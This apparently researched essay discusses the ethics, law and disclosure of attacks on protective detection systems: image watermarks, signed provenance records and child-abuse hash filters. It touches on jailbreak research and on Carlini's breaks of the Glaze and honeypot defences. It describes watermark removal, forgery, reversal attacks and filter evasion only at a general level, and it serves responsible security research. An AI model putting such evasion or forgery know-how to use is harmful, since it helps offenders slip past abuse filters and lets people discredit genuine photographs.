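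For the best-known result on combined methods, Young and colleagues imagined an operator that uses secure servers to give each picture a signed record and a watermark, and to store its fingerprint (a perceptual hash) in a database. They then worked out what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. For example, the record could be missing while the watermark is readable and the fingerprint matches.

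They found 60 such combinations of results, and 20 of them gave high confidence. All 20 met one of two conditions:

- the picture still has its signed record, and the hash in the record matches the picture; or
- the record is missing, but the watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches.

The 60 combinations aren't equally likely, so the result doesn't mean that the method works for a third of pictures. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no mark until more companies adopt C2PA. High confidence means only that the picture is an exact copy of the one somebody signed. Because Young and colleagues made a valid C2PA record the standard for high confidence, a watermark or fingerprint alone could never reach it. The standard is reasonable, but Microsoft helped found C2PA and so isn't a neutral judge of the competing methods.

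The Nikon forgeries show why the assumption about secure servers matters. Before tools checked for revocation, a fake signed by a Z6III had a valid record and a matching hash, so it met the first of the two conditions. Young and colleagues say that a conventional offline camera can't provide high confidence, and recommend putting secure hardware in cameras to protect the signing process. Protecting the key alone wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who never needed to steal it. The camera also has to control which pictures reach the part that signs them, a difficulty Young and colleagues recognise in signing systems generally. Even so, their list of recent cameras with C2PA includes the Z6III, although Nikon had suspended the feature four months earlier.

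Publishing attacks by category suits legislators and website designers, but an engineer would learn less from it because a list of possible attacks doesn't show how often each one succeeds against a particular product. Microsoft also didn't publish failure rates for its own systems, which would have been a harder test of its openness. It made no binding commitment to follow the report's recommendations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably, yet new laws*. Farid, who was not involved in the study, thought that adopting the recommendations across the industry would make it significantly harder to deceive the public, though skilled attackers would still get through.

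### Making a real photograph look synthetic

Young and colleagues also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. Some of these attacks don't require a technical flaw.

Somebody could discredit a genuine photograph even if the signature on its record is valid and the AI company has done nothing wrong. They could make a trivial edit with an AI tool, which would truthfully record that AI changed part of the picture. If a website then reduced this record to an "AI-generated" label, people might conclude that the event never happened.

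Websites have to fix this by changing how they display the record, so there is no bug for a researcher to report privately, and an embargo would accomplish very little. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit was and, if possible, a small copy of the original picture. Any site can start doing this as soon as it hears about the problem, so prompt publication helps.

Passing off an AI-generated picture as a real photograph can involve a security failure. An attacker might strip the picture's marks and sign it with a stolen camera certificate. A researcher who discovers this should tell the certificate's issuer privately, because revoking the certificate can stop the attack if verification tools check for revoked certificates.

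### Removing a watermark and forging one

Young and colleagues cite work presented in 2025 that achieved "near-perfect" removal of watermarks from images and audio with little loss of quality. One of the methods had won a public competition. They also cite evidence that editing a picture with some AI models can break watermarks that withstand ordinary changes, so people may remove a watermark by accident.

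Publishing a way to remove watermarks probably does less harm than publishing a way to evade an abuse-image filter, because anyone can already make fakes with an open-source generator that adds no watermark. Publicising removal rates may also remind people that a missing watermark proves little. Researchers should still tell the watermark's operator about the method first, particularly if it has licensed its detector to newsrooms that need a warning.

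Forging a watermark is more dangerous to individuals. If an attacker copies the watermark from an AI-generated picture onto a real photograph, the operator's own program will identify the photo as synthetic. Young and colleagues think this is difficult with conventional methods but not impossible, especially with machine learning.

The operator may be able to fix this weakness even for pictures already in circulation. The forged watermark contains the identifying number of a different picture. If the operator stored a fingerprint of that picture, it can compare the fingerprint with the photograph carrying the forged watermark and see that they don't match. An attacker might try to make the photograph match the fingerprint too, but would then have to defeat both systems with one picture. An embargo is worthwhile because it gives the operator time to add this comparison. An operator that never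 stored fingerprints can add it only for new pictures.

Public programs that read watermarks make these flaws easier to find. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker can learn how a watermark works by repeatedly testing images on such a program. They want operators to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making it public. But California's AI Transparency Act, as they describe it, requires AI companies to offer a public detection tool from August 2026. A public tool also lets independent researchers measure how often the watermark fails, so the operator should tell them where to report what they find.

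The Act also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Young and colleagues object that this isn't technically possible, which is a fair criticism of "permanent". But the Act requires this only as far as it is technically feasible, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in lighter requirements. Published removal rates from independent researchers would give legislators a better basis for deciding what is feasible.

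### Watermarks, signatures and detectors compared

The operator of a forensic detector can retrain it after an attack. In Microsoft's experiments, training a detector on attacked pictures cut a black-box attack's success rate from 41% to 2%, although a new attack might succeed more often. The table compares retraining with the repairs available for watermarks and signatures.

| | Invisible watermark | Signed record | Forensic detector |
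|---|---|---|---|
| Who should hear first | The generator's operator, which can warn anyone licensed to read the watermark | The maker of the camera or software, the certificate's issuer and the developers of checking tools | The company that runs it, or the developers and known forensic laboratories if anyone can download it |
| What they can fix | The watermark in new pictures, and the checks that the operator makes before reporting a match | The signing software, the certificates and the tools' handling of revocation | The detector itself, though old downloaded copies keep running |
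| What happens to pictures already in circulation | They keep the old watermark, which attackers can still remove | Genuine and forged signatures both fail once the tools check for revocation | Examiners can retest them, but somebody has to find the earlier verdicts |

None of these repairs helps a person who checked a picture before the flaw came out and hasn't looked at it since. Nikon emailed the photographers who had registered for its service, but a picture editor who had verified one of their photographs in early September wouldn't have received that email and might still have the picture on file as authentic. Nikon had no list of such people, so it also needed a public notice telling anyone who had relied on a Z6III signature to check the picture again by other means.

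## What do ethics reviews and the law require of researchers?

Horshack could post his method on a photography forum without anyone's approval. A university researcher may have to satisfy a review board before an experiment and a conference's reviewers after it, and must obey the law throughout. Nobody designed these checks for detection systems that protect people, and a project can pass all of them and still put abuse victims at risk.

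### The Menlo Report's principles

Security researchers often start with the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts older rules for medical and behavioural research to experiments on computers and networks, which can affect people the researcher never meets. The table applies the report's four principles to a planned test of whether small changes can get a picture past a widely used hash function.

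| Principle | What it asks | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people choose whether to take part, and protect those who can't choose | Keep abuse victims' pictures out of the experiment, and don't send forged matches to moderators who never agreed to take part |
| Beneficence | Reduce the harm, then weigh what remains against the benefit | Run the test on its own computers, and decide beforehand whom to notify and what to withhold |
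| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly | Ask what the victims, who bear most of the risk, would gain |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, be open about methods and answer for the results | Take legal advice on the pictures and software, and publish enough for others to judge the claim |

Justice is the easiest of these to neglect. The team gets a publication and the hash function's owner gets a free test, while a successful evasion mainly harms children. Reporting the method privately may help those children more than publishing it.

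The principles can also conflict, since publishing a method serves openness but may go against beneficence. Researchers can avoid some of these conflicts by planning. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security research on language software, describes a team that scanned internet traffic to study the war's effect on Ukraine's critical infrastructure. The team made sure its scans interrupted nothing. It also let people opt out and worked with a charity to warn the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. To test whether an attacker could recover private data from a language model, another team planted fake secrets in the training data and tried to recover those. Researchers could similarly use pictures of adult volunteers to test for leakage from image hashes.

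### Why a university board may have nothing to review

University review boards exist mainly to protect the people researchers study. In the United States, a "human subject" is someone a researcher interacts with or obtains identifiable private information about. A team that runs a hash function on public photographs usually has no human subjects, so the board may decide that the project doesn't need its approval.

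A full review might not help much either. Under federal rules, American boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as risks of the research. A board could reasonably treat an offender's later use of a published attack as such an effect. The rule sensibly keeps boards from blocking studies because they dislike the political consequences. But it also lets a board approve a project without considering the children whose pictures get past the filter.

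Lent and colleagues obtained approval from Aalborg University's ethics committee for their survey, in which they read published papers and analysed information about the people who wrote them. But someone building a working method of evading an abuse filter might never need to seek ethics approval.

### What conferences ask

Conferences fill part of this gap. USENIX Security, where the Leuven paper on natural errors appeared, requires researchers to discuss the ethics of their work and to explain why they withhold any code or data. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a code of ethics, and its reviewers can refer a paper to specialists for a separate ethics review. The main language-processing conferences hold researchers to the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Lent and colleagues point out that a general code can't give exact guidance for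 every dilemma.

These reviews also come late. A conference can reject a paper, but many researchers have already posted a preprint by then. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's preprint was online for more than a year before the conference version. It contained no evasion method, but if it had, the conference could not have recalled it.

Reviewing a paper can also create a dilemma. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) imagine a reviewer who learns from a confidential manuscript that her employer's software has a severe flaw. Telling her employer would protect its users but betray the researchers' trust. Researchers who have already notified the company spare the reviewer this choice.

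In another of their cases, which Lent and colleagues retell, researchers find a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients, and nobody can repair it because the manufacturer has gone out of business. A person who judges actions by their results might keep quiet to spare the patients worry. Someone who thinks that people have rights regardless of the results might publish, because patients are entitled to make informed decisions about their own bodies.

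The argument from rights does not apply well to research on evading an abuse filter. Publishing the method informs platforms and offenders, but it leaves the child in the picture with nothing to decide. Someone who takes rights seriously might even object that the researcher imposes a risk on victims without their consent. The argument works better for Take It Down, whose users can decide whether to submit a hash.

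### What 80 papers reported

Lent and colleagues tested how far researchers follow these norms. They searched an archive of language-processing research and selected 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences, dated 2019 to 2024. For each paper, they checked the ethics section if it had one, then checked other likely sections, and finally searched the text for relevant words.

| What they looked for | Result |
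|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 41 of 80 papers |
| Possible misuse of the work | 37% of papers |
| Dual use, meaning that a technology has both legitimate and harmful uses | None |
| A statement that coordinated disclosure took place | None |
| No usable code released | 36% of papers |

The result on disclosure covers only what the papers reported, and some researchers may have written to a company without mentioning it. Many of the papers also attacked BERT and RoBERTa, older language models that anyone can download, and a private warning would have protected few of their users. But papers on OpenAI's models didn't report notifying the company either. A sentence saying so would have been easy to add, so its absence suggests that neither the researchers nor the reviewers expected one.

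The zero for dual use is less alarming because Lent and colleagues counted misuse separately, and more than a third of the papers considered that criminals might misuse the work.

Some papers, especially those proposing a defence, claimed to carry no risk. One said that nobody could misuse its defence, but another paper in the sample recognised that attackers could study a defence to get around it. A paper on a new image detector carries the same risk.

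The survey covered language software, so its percentages may not hold for image detectors. Disclosure practice for image detectors is mixed. The Leuven team notified Apple and Microsoft, but Kim and colleagues do not report notifying Hive.

Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. For a model from a small organisation, they suggest emailing its developers or opening an issue on the site that hosts it. Email is safer for a protective detection system, because an issue is usually public and would reveal the flaw. They also ask researchers who withhold code to consider whether they should publish at all. The answer will often be yes, at least for an error rate.

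### Why outsiders test on substitutes

The law prevents most researchers from testing an abuse filter on the images it is supposed to catch. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the new law, confirms that it is a crime in Britain to create, possess or distribute child abuse images, including AI-generated ones, so researchers can't generate test images instead. Someone charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but they would have to persuade a court.

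US federal law also bans knowing possession, with no general exemption for research or security testing.

Outsiders therefore use other pictures, such as the dogs and celebrities in the NeuralHash tests. How much the substitution matters depends on what they are measuring. Because a hash function doesn't identify what a picture shows, an evasion that works on holiday photographs will probably work on abuse images too, though perhaps not at the same rate.

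Rates of accidental error are much less reliable. In the Leuven test, NeuralHash produced 12 false matches on a large set of faces and none on an equally large set without people. Suppose a collection of the same size were half faces, and faces matched only other faces. Only a quarter of the pairs would be pairs of faces, so the expected number of false matches would fall from 12 to 3. If a tenth of the pictures were faces, only 1% of the pairs would be pairs of faces, and the expected number would be 0.12. The same hash function can therefore look good or bad depending on which pictures the researcher could legally obtain, and outsiders cannot tell which collection is most like the real one.

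Classifiers are even harder to test with substitutes because they are supposed to recognise the content itself. Knowing that a classifier correctly ignores a picture of a dog reveals almost nothing about which abuse images it would miss. Prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia could measure their classifiers' error rates on seized material, but a university team couldn't repeat the test.

It would be safer for a hotline to run a researcher's program on its own computers and return only the totals, so that the researcher never saw a picture. This would work well for measuring accidental errors. Testing evasion would be harder, because the hotline would have to create altered copies of abuse images and might need legal authority to do so. It would also have to spare staff for the work.

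### Britain's authorised testers

Britain has begun to make an exception for companies and charities that test AI models. Previously, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), a developer who created an abuse image while checking a model's safeguards could be criminally liable, so developers could not test the safeguards properly.

The UK government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. The responsible minister's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) shows that the plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent.

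According to a UK government policy paper, the new law lets a minister create the defence through regulations, but only for people the minister has authorised. Researchers who start testing before they are authorised do not have this defence, even if they mean well.

It is also unclear whether this defence will cover testing an upload filter, because the government has presented it as a way to find out whether AI models can produce illegal images. Testing a hash function raises the same legal problem as testing a model, and an independent test at an authorised charity would fill a serious gap in the evidence.

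The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This could affect people who build forensic detectors, since they might want a copy of an offender's generator to train a detector on its pictures. The Act provides a defence for anyone who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for the security services and Ofcom. The offence was not in force when the Act became law.

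Publishing could also raise a legal problem in Britain, which already bans possessing written guidance on sexually abusing children. The law's definition of abuse includes distributing indecent photographs of children, so a step-by-step guide to sharing them undetected might arguably qualify. People with a legitimate reason for possessing the guide have a defence, and a paper that only reports a success rate should be safe. Anyone planning to publish more than that in Britain should talk to a lawyer first.

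### When does testing count as hacking?

A researcher who uses only lawful pictures may still break the law by testing somebody else's system. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examines attacks on machine-learning systems under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Its example is a hypothetical customer of an online image-recognition service who has agreed to terms like Google's, including a ban on reverse engineering.

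They considered two parts of the Act. One bans entering a computer without permission, or exceeding the permission one has, to obtain information. The other bans sending code or commands that deliberately damage a computer. At the time, appeals courts disagreed about what it meant to exceed permission. Courts covering Texas and Illinois used a broad reading, under which breaking a website's terms could be enough. Those covering New York and California used a narrow reading, under which a person generally had to get around a technical barrier.

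The table gives their conclusions for the attacks most relevant to protective detection systems.

| Attack | Illegal access, narrow reading | Illegal access, broad reading | Illegal damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a picture to get the answer the attacker wants | No | No | No |
| Copying a detector by recording its answers to many queries | No | Possible | No |
| Recovering private training data from its answers | No | Possible | No |
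| Corrupting the data it learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Exploiting ordinary software flaws in the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Evasion and forged matches both belong in the first row, so the attacks that can harm victims most directly carried the least legal risk under this law. The law protects computers, and an evasion leaves the computer working normally. This conclusion applies to a few test queries, but someone who flooded a platform with forged matches might legally be found to have damaged it, since people have faced liability under the same provision for mass emails that overwhelmed a system.

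Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrow reading and thought this would improve security. Criminals ignore terms of service, but honest researchers who read them may abandon a useful test. If companies couldn't rely on their terms, they would have more reason to build technical protection.

The Court did adopt a narrow reading in June 2021, by six votes to three, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had taken money to look someone up in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. It left open whether a contract or policy alone could put information off limits.

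The decision makes it less likely that a researcher with a legitimate account commits a federal crime by testing a commercial detector. It doesn't stop the company from closing the account or suing. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court decided in 2022 that collecting public profiles probably wasn't hacking, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The Justice Department also revised its guidelines in 2022 to say that prosecutors should not charge people for security research done in good faith. Lent and colleagues note that this is a policy rather than a law, so it doesn't make the research legal. It also doesn't bind private companies, which can sue for losses under the hacking law.

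These rules mostly concern what a researcher does to a computer. According to *Policy Pulse*, nobody has faced charges under the Act solely for publishing a demonstration of an attack, so Microsoft's warning to Nightmare Eclipse had no direct precedent.

### Extracted and leaked code

A researcher who runs a hash function on their own computer avoids most problems under hacking law, because they aren't entering anyone else's system. They still have to consider how they got the code.

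People extracted NeuralHash from Apple devices, whose owners had normally accepted a licence. Lent and colleagues report that security researchers widely accept reverse engineering of software on one's own machine, even when it breaks the licence, if the researcher puts public safety first. This ethical norm does not stop a company from suing for breach of contract. US copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks that protect software, but an exemption covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. According to *Policy Pulse*, the exemption runs until October 2027.

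Using PhotoDNA's leaked code is legally riskier. US trade-secret law permits people to reverse engineer a product they obtained properly, but knowingly acquiring a secret that someone else obtained improperly can be illegal. A researcher who never agreed to a PhotoDNA licence probably hasn't broken one, though they may infringe copyright by copying the program. The code's wide availability weakens any claim that it is still secret, but doesn't give researchers the right to use it.

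Kohno and colleagues imagine a related dilemma in which a data breach exposes records from an AI hiring tool. Studying the records might reveal unfair bias, but would further invade the privacy of the people in them. Leaked PhotoDNA code contains no abuse images, so studying it doesn't expose victims in that way. Using the code to measure accidental errors is easier to defend than using it to work out an attack.

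Microsoft's cooperation with the Leuven researchers is encouraging, but it gives the next researcher no legal protection.

### Britain's computer-misuse reform

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no specific defence for security research. A Belfast security consultant told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone mistakenly linked his research to the 2017 WannaCry attack (*Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*).

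The security minister said in December 2025 that the government was considering a legal defence for researchers. In February 2026, MPs withdrew two proposals on the subject after ministers gave assurances about their plans, according to the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform. In the King's Speech in May, the government promised reform through a National Security Bill.

*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, a report in The Record, describes a proposed legal defence for researchers, citing sources who had seen the plans. The defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They would also need British nationality and a professional accreditation held by only about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people working in the sector. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

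This defence would do almost nothing for someone testing a protective detection system. Sending altered pictures to a live detector isn't scanning, and the researcher has to confirm that the detector misses them to have a finding to report. *Policy Pulse* also reports that the draft excluded academic research. The government's reported fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover is reasonable, but companies could easily dismiss reports from researchers who had to stop before confirming a flaw.

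Portugal protects more people but still sets firm conditions. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes a 2025 law there that exempts good-faith researchers from punishment if they act only to find flaws, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods. Researchers must also delete any data they obtained, and have 10 days to do so after the flaw has been dealt with. That deadline suits software that can be patched, but it might never arrive for a hash function that nobody replaces.

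## Is it wrong to attack a protective system for sport?

A researcher can obey the hacking laws, satisfy a review board and still attack a detector mainly for fun. Whether that is wrong depends on what "for sport" means. It can mean enjoying the work, as a surgeon may enjoy operating, or publishing a successful attack only for the win, when nobody learns anything new from it and nobody can act on it.

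In 2020, Carlini and Farid said that attacks on deepfake detectors should not simply be considered a sport. In 2024, Carlini said that he attacks systems mainly for fun. The two statements are consistent if he was warning against pointless attacks in 2020 and describing his own enjoyment in 2024.

### What Zhao and Carlini said

The 2024 statement arose from a dispute over Glaze, a tool meant to protect artists from imitation. Ben Zhao, a computer science professor at the University of Chicago and one of Glaze's makers, had criticised Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Somebody forwarded the messages to Carlini, who thought Zhao was accusing him of not caring about improving security or about the people his attacks affected.

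Carlini admitted part of this. He wrote that he isn't driven by a desire to do good, and that public defenders and homeless shelter workers are better people than he is. He likes puzzles, and sees defences as puzzles to solve. But he denied that this made him careless, and described how he had tried to limit the harm from his discoveries. He also thought the work was important, because people can't fix flaws they don't know about and few others want to look for them.

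Zhao's team was more polite in its official reply. They didn't question the attackers' motives, though they complained that the attackers underestimated how much trouble artists would take to protect their work. On the Glaze Project's main page, Zhao writes that he and his team aren't interested in profit, and the page lists their main goals as learning new things and making a positive impact on the world. So curiosity is part of their motivation too, though Carlini is unusual in putting fun first.

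Carlini and Zhao had cooperated before. An earlier defence from Zhao's group planted decoys in a model to catch attackers. Carlini defeated it in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), and thanked Zhao and Shawn Shan for giving him their code and discussing the defence with him.

Carlini's account of his own conduct supports his claim that someone can enjoy attacking systems and still be careful. He had known for months about a flaw in Malaysia's passport and immigration system but couldn't find anyone to report it to, so he used the essay to ask for a contact. The essay revealed that the flaw existed but not how to exploit it. Carlini chose which examples to include, but the Glaze Project confirms that he and his co-authors shared their attack before publishing it.

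The attackers got a paper out of attacking Glaze, while artists would have to treat their pictures again, which they hadn't agreed to do. This is a fair complaint whatever the attackers' motives were, and even if they didn't enjoy the work.

### Does the motive matter?

If two researchers release the same tool for evading a filter on the same day, one for fun and one out of concern for children, they do the same harm to a child whose picture gets past the filter.

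Motives can still help predict what someone will do. A researcher who mainly wants to win may rush to publish before a rival or release a flashy tool that nobody needs. A company deciding whether to share sensitive material could reasonably worry about this, but it should give more weight to how the researcher has handled flaws they found in the past, because anyone can claim to have good motives. A researcher who is convinced they are doing good may also think too little about how an offender would use the work.

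Enjoyment also motivates necessary work. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini said he had probably helped to break more defences for image classifiers than all other researchers combined. He thought this was mostly because he enjoyed it and got there first. He has also found flaws in systems people were using. More than half of the popular Chrome extensions examined in his first research paper were vulnerable, which affected millions of users. He and his co-authors reported the flaws before publishing.

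If so few people want to do this work, it would be foolish to turn away those who find it fun, but that doesn't excuse everything they might publish. Carlini says that people are most productive when their work both interests them and is important, and enjoying the work doesn't make it important.

### Risks that victims never agreed to

The most serious objection to publishing an attack for sport is that the researcher gets the credit while other people bear the risk. Children in abuse images can't consent to that risk, and many will never know about it.

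If researchers needed every victim's consent, though, they could never test an abuse filter, and offenders would keep looking for flaws without asking. The victims also never agreed to depend on an untested filter. A researcher who tests a filter privately and reports the result to its maker adds very little risk. So the lack of consent is a reason to be careful about what to publish, but not to stop testing.

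Researchers could also consult people who can speak for victims, such as a survivors' group or a reporting hotline. A survivors' group might accept publishing a miss rate because it could push platforms to improve, yet object to releasing a tool that anyone can download. Its members may disagree, and they can't consent on behalf of every child. But a researcher who would be embarrassed to explain the project to them should probably reconsider it.

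People who defend attack research reply that people trust untested systems more than they should. They are right, so each new defence needs somebody to try seriously to break it. Carlini points out that a standard set of attacks isn't enough, because the attack that matters is the one designed for that particular defence. The argument is much weaker when everyone responsible for a system already knows it is broken. It is also convenient for people who dislike the system for other reasons. An opponent of message scanning who says a filter creates false confidence should check that somebody really has that confidence.

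### What another break adds

Carlini broke the honeypot defence two and a half hours after first looking at its code. He described his attacks as simple modifications of well-known methods and wrote that breaking a published defence should require a new approach. He told Cognitive Revolution that he had broken another defence, published at a leading security conference, in an hour or two. He said he was "not developing new science".

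These breaks were still useful because they showed that particular defences didn't work and how little effort breaking them took. Carlini argues that somebody has to publish this, since people who already know a defence is easy to break won't write a paper about it. He recorded his work on the honeypot defence keystroke by keystroke. That was reasonable for an academic proposal, but a similar recording of an attack on an abuse filter would show offenders how to evade it. For such a filter, publishing the number of hours the attack took would be enough.

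Engineers learn much less from the next attack on the same system. If a platform's engineers think there is a 60% chance that someone can easily evade their filter, and a convincing attack raises this to 98%, another attack can add at most two percentage points. It may help offenders far more than that, particularly if it comes with a tool that is easier to use.

Researchers who need publications have an incentive to look for easy targets. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising flaw makes a simpler and more compelling paper than a gradual improvement in security. An attacker has to show only one failure, while someone proposing a defence has to show that it withstands every attack they tried, and a later attack may still prove them wrong. They also have to check whether the defence weakens another protection, such as privacy.

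Some of the strongest criticism comes from Rando, one of Carlini's co-authors on the Glaze attack. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), he complained that jailbreaks, or attacks on chatbots' safeguards, were becoming a contest for the best score, as the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet had been. He wanted researchers to look for new kinds of weakness instead. In the version on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine-learning conference, he advises them to avoid new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason.

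Some evidence suggests that a high score is a poor guide to an attack's usefulness. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much different attacks helped people make a language model safer. An attack's success rate was only weakly related to how much it helped. The attacks that were most useful individually didn't necessarily make the best collection, perhaps because people learned the same thing from some of them. These results are about language models, and success rates might be a better guide for an engineer repairing an image filter.

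Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a decade of considerable effort has brought slow progress even on simple problems, such as protecting an image classifier from tiny changes to a picture. One more attack is therefore unlikely to lead to a solution. But they blame the slow progress partly on poor testing, so the field still needs people who are good at breaking defenses.

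A later attack can also teach artists something they can use. LightShed, which came a year after the Glaze attack, recognised pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. A company could therefore search a large collection for protected pictures and remove the protection from only those. The researchers described their work as an urgent call for better tools and not an attack, but it was plainly an attack as well.

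### Two invented papers

Suppose messaging companies use a detector to find known abuse images, and a regulator is about to decide whether the companies may suspend accounts automatically when the detector finds one. The detector's maker says it flags one in a million innocent images.

One researcher runs the detector on 5 million lawful images. At the maker's stated rate, she should get about 5 false flags, but she gets 100, or one in 50,000, which chance can't plausibly explain. She sends the result to the maker, gives it six weeks to check her work, and publishes the rate before the regulator decides. If the companies scan a billion lawful images a year, they should expect about 20,000 false flags instead of 1,000. The regulator may require a person to check each match before anyone loses an account.

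Another researcher speeds up a published evasion attack from 60 seconds per picture to 45 and releases a program that anybody can run. An offender with 1,000 pictures would save about four hours of computer time, which hardly matters because the computer can run overnight. The program matters much more, since the offender no longer has to write one. The detection system's maker already knew it had to stop this attack, and the researcher could have sent it the faster version privately.

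Suppose that she did the work for fun and hoped to embarrass the maker, while he wanted to protect children. Her paper is still the better one. Publishing his would be wrong because the improvement is tiny and the only people who gain much from the program are offenders. That makes it close to publishing only to win, even though he never thought of it as a game.

The regulator might overreact to her paper and stop the scanning altogether, and victims would then lose some protection. Her pictures may also differ from the ones people send each other, so she has to explain what she tested. But her result could prevent thousands of wrongful suspensions, and it doesn't show anyone how to evade the detector.

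His paper would be harder to judge if he had cut the attack time from a week to a minute. That would have made the attack practical against a large collection, and platforms would need to know. He could tell them and publish the new speed without releasing the program.

### Questions to ask before starting

The differences between the two papers suggest four questions to ask before spending six months on a project, when a bad one is easiest to drop.

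| Question | Measuring false flags | Speeding up a known evasion |
|---|---|---|
| What decision could the result change? | Whether companies may suspend accounts automatically | None, since the maker already needs to repair the filter |
| Who can act on it? | The regulator, the maker and the companies | Mostly offenders, once the program is public |
| Is it already known? | No, there was only the maker's own figure | Yes, apart from the 15 seconds |
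| Would a harmless substitute target show the same? | No, because the rate belongs to this detector | Probably, using a similar hash function that no platform relies on |

Researchers are poor judges of their own projects. In an essay on ICLR Blogposts, Rando acknowledges the objection that people tend to think their own paper is the one worth writing, and that reviewers should help decide. But reviewers usually see a paper only after someone has written it. A researcher could write down the answers at the start and show them to someone who won't share the credit, such as an engineer at a hotline.

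It is fair to ask what decision a result could change, even in basic research, which often has no immediate use. The decision can be modest, such as whether other researchers should build on a new defence, but it should be weightier if the attack could hurt people. A researcher can attack a classifier that sorts pictures of dogs just because somebody might find the result interesting, but that isn't a good enough reason to publish an evasion of an abuse filter.

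People who can act on a result should be able to do so before offenders can use it. If nobody can act, the researcher may still want to investigate, but should expect to keep the method private, as Carlini did with Berkeley's enrolment system. Makers and platforms are the obvious people to ask whether anyone can act. They may also know about unpublished flaws, so a literature search isn't enough to establish that a weakness is new.

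Repeating a known result is sometimes worthwhile. Spawning claimed to have bypassed Glaze while promoting a rival approach, so a more careful test by others was useful. PhotoDNA's false-match rate is also worth retesting, because the Leuven researchers relied on pictures of celebrities. Finding a third way to evade PhotoDNA would be much less useful.

Researchers can often learn what they want to know from a target that nobody depends on. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen defences to teach other researchers how to test their own, and its authors didn't believe that any deployed system relied on them. A researcher studying perceptual hashes could attack NeuralHash, which Apple never used for scanning, or build a new function on the same principles. Attacking a substitute won't show how often a real filter fails, and the filter's maker may dismiss a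 result from a different function. The researcher can then test the real filter privately and report the result to its maker. Someone who mainly enjoys the puzzle loses very little by starting with the substitute, since it can be just as hard to break.
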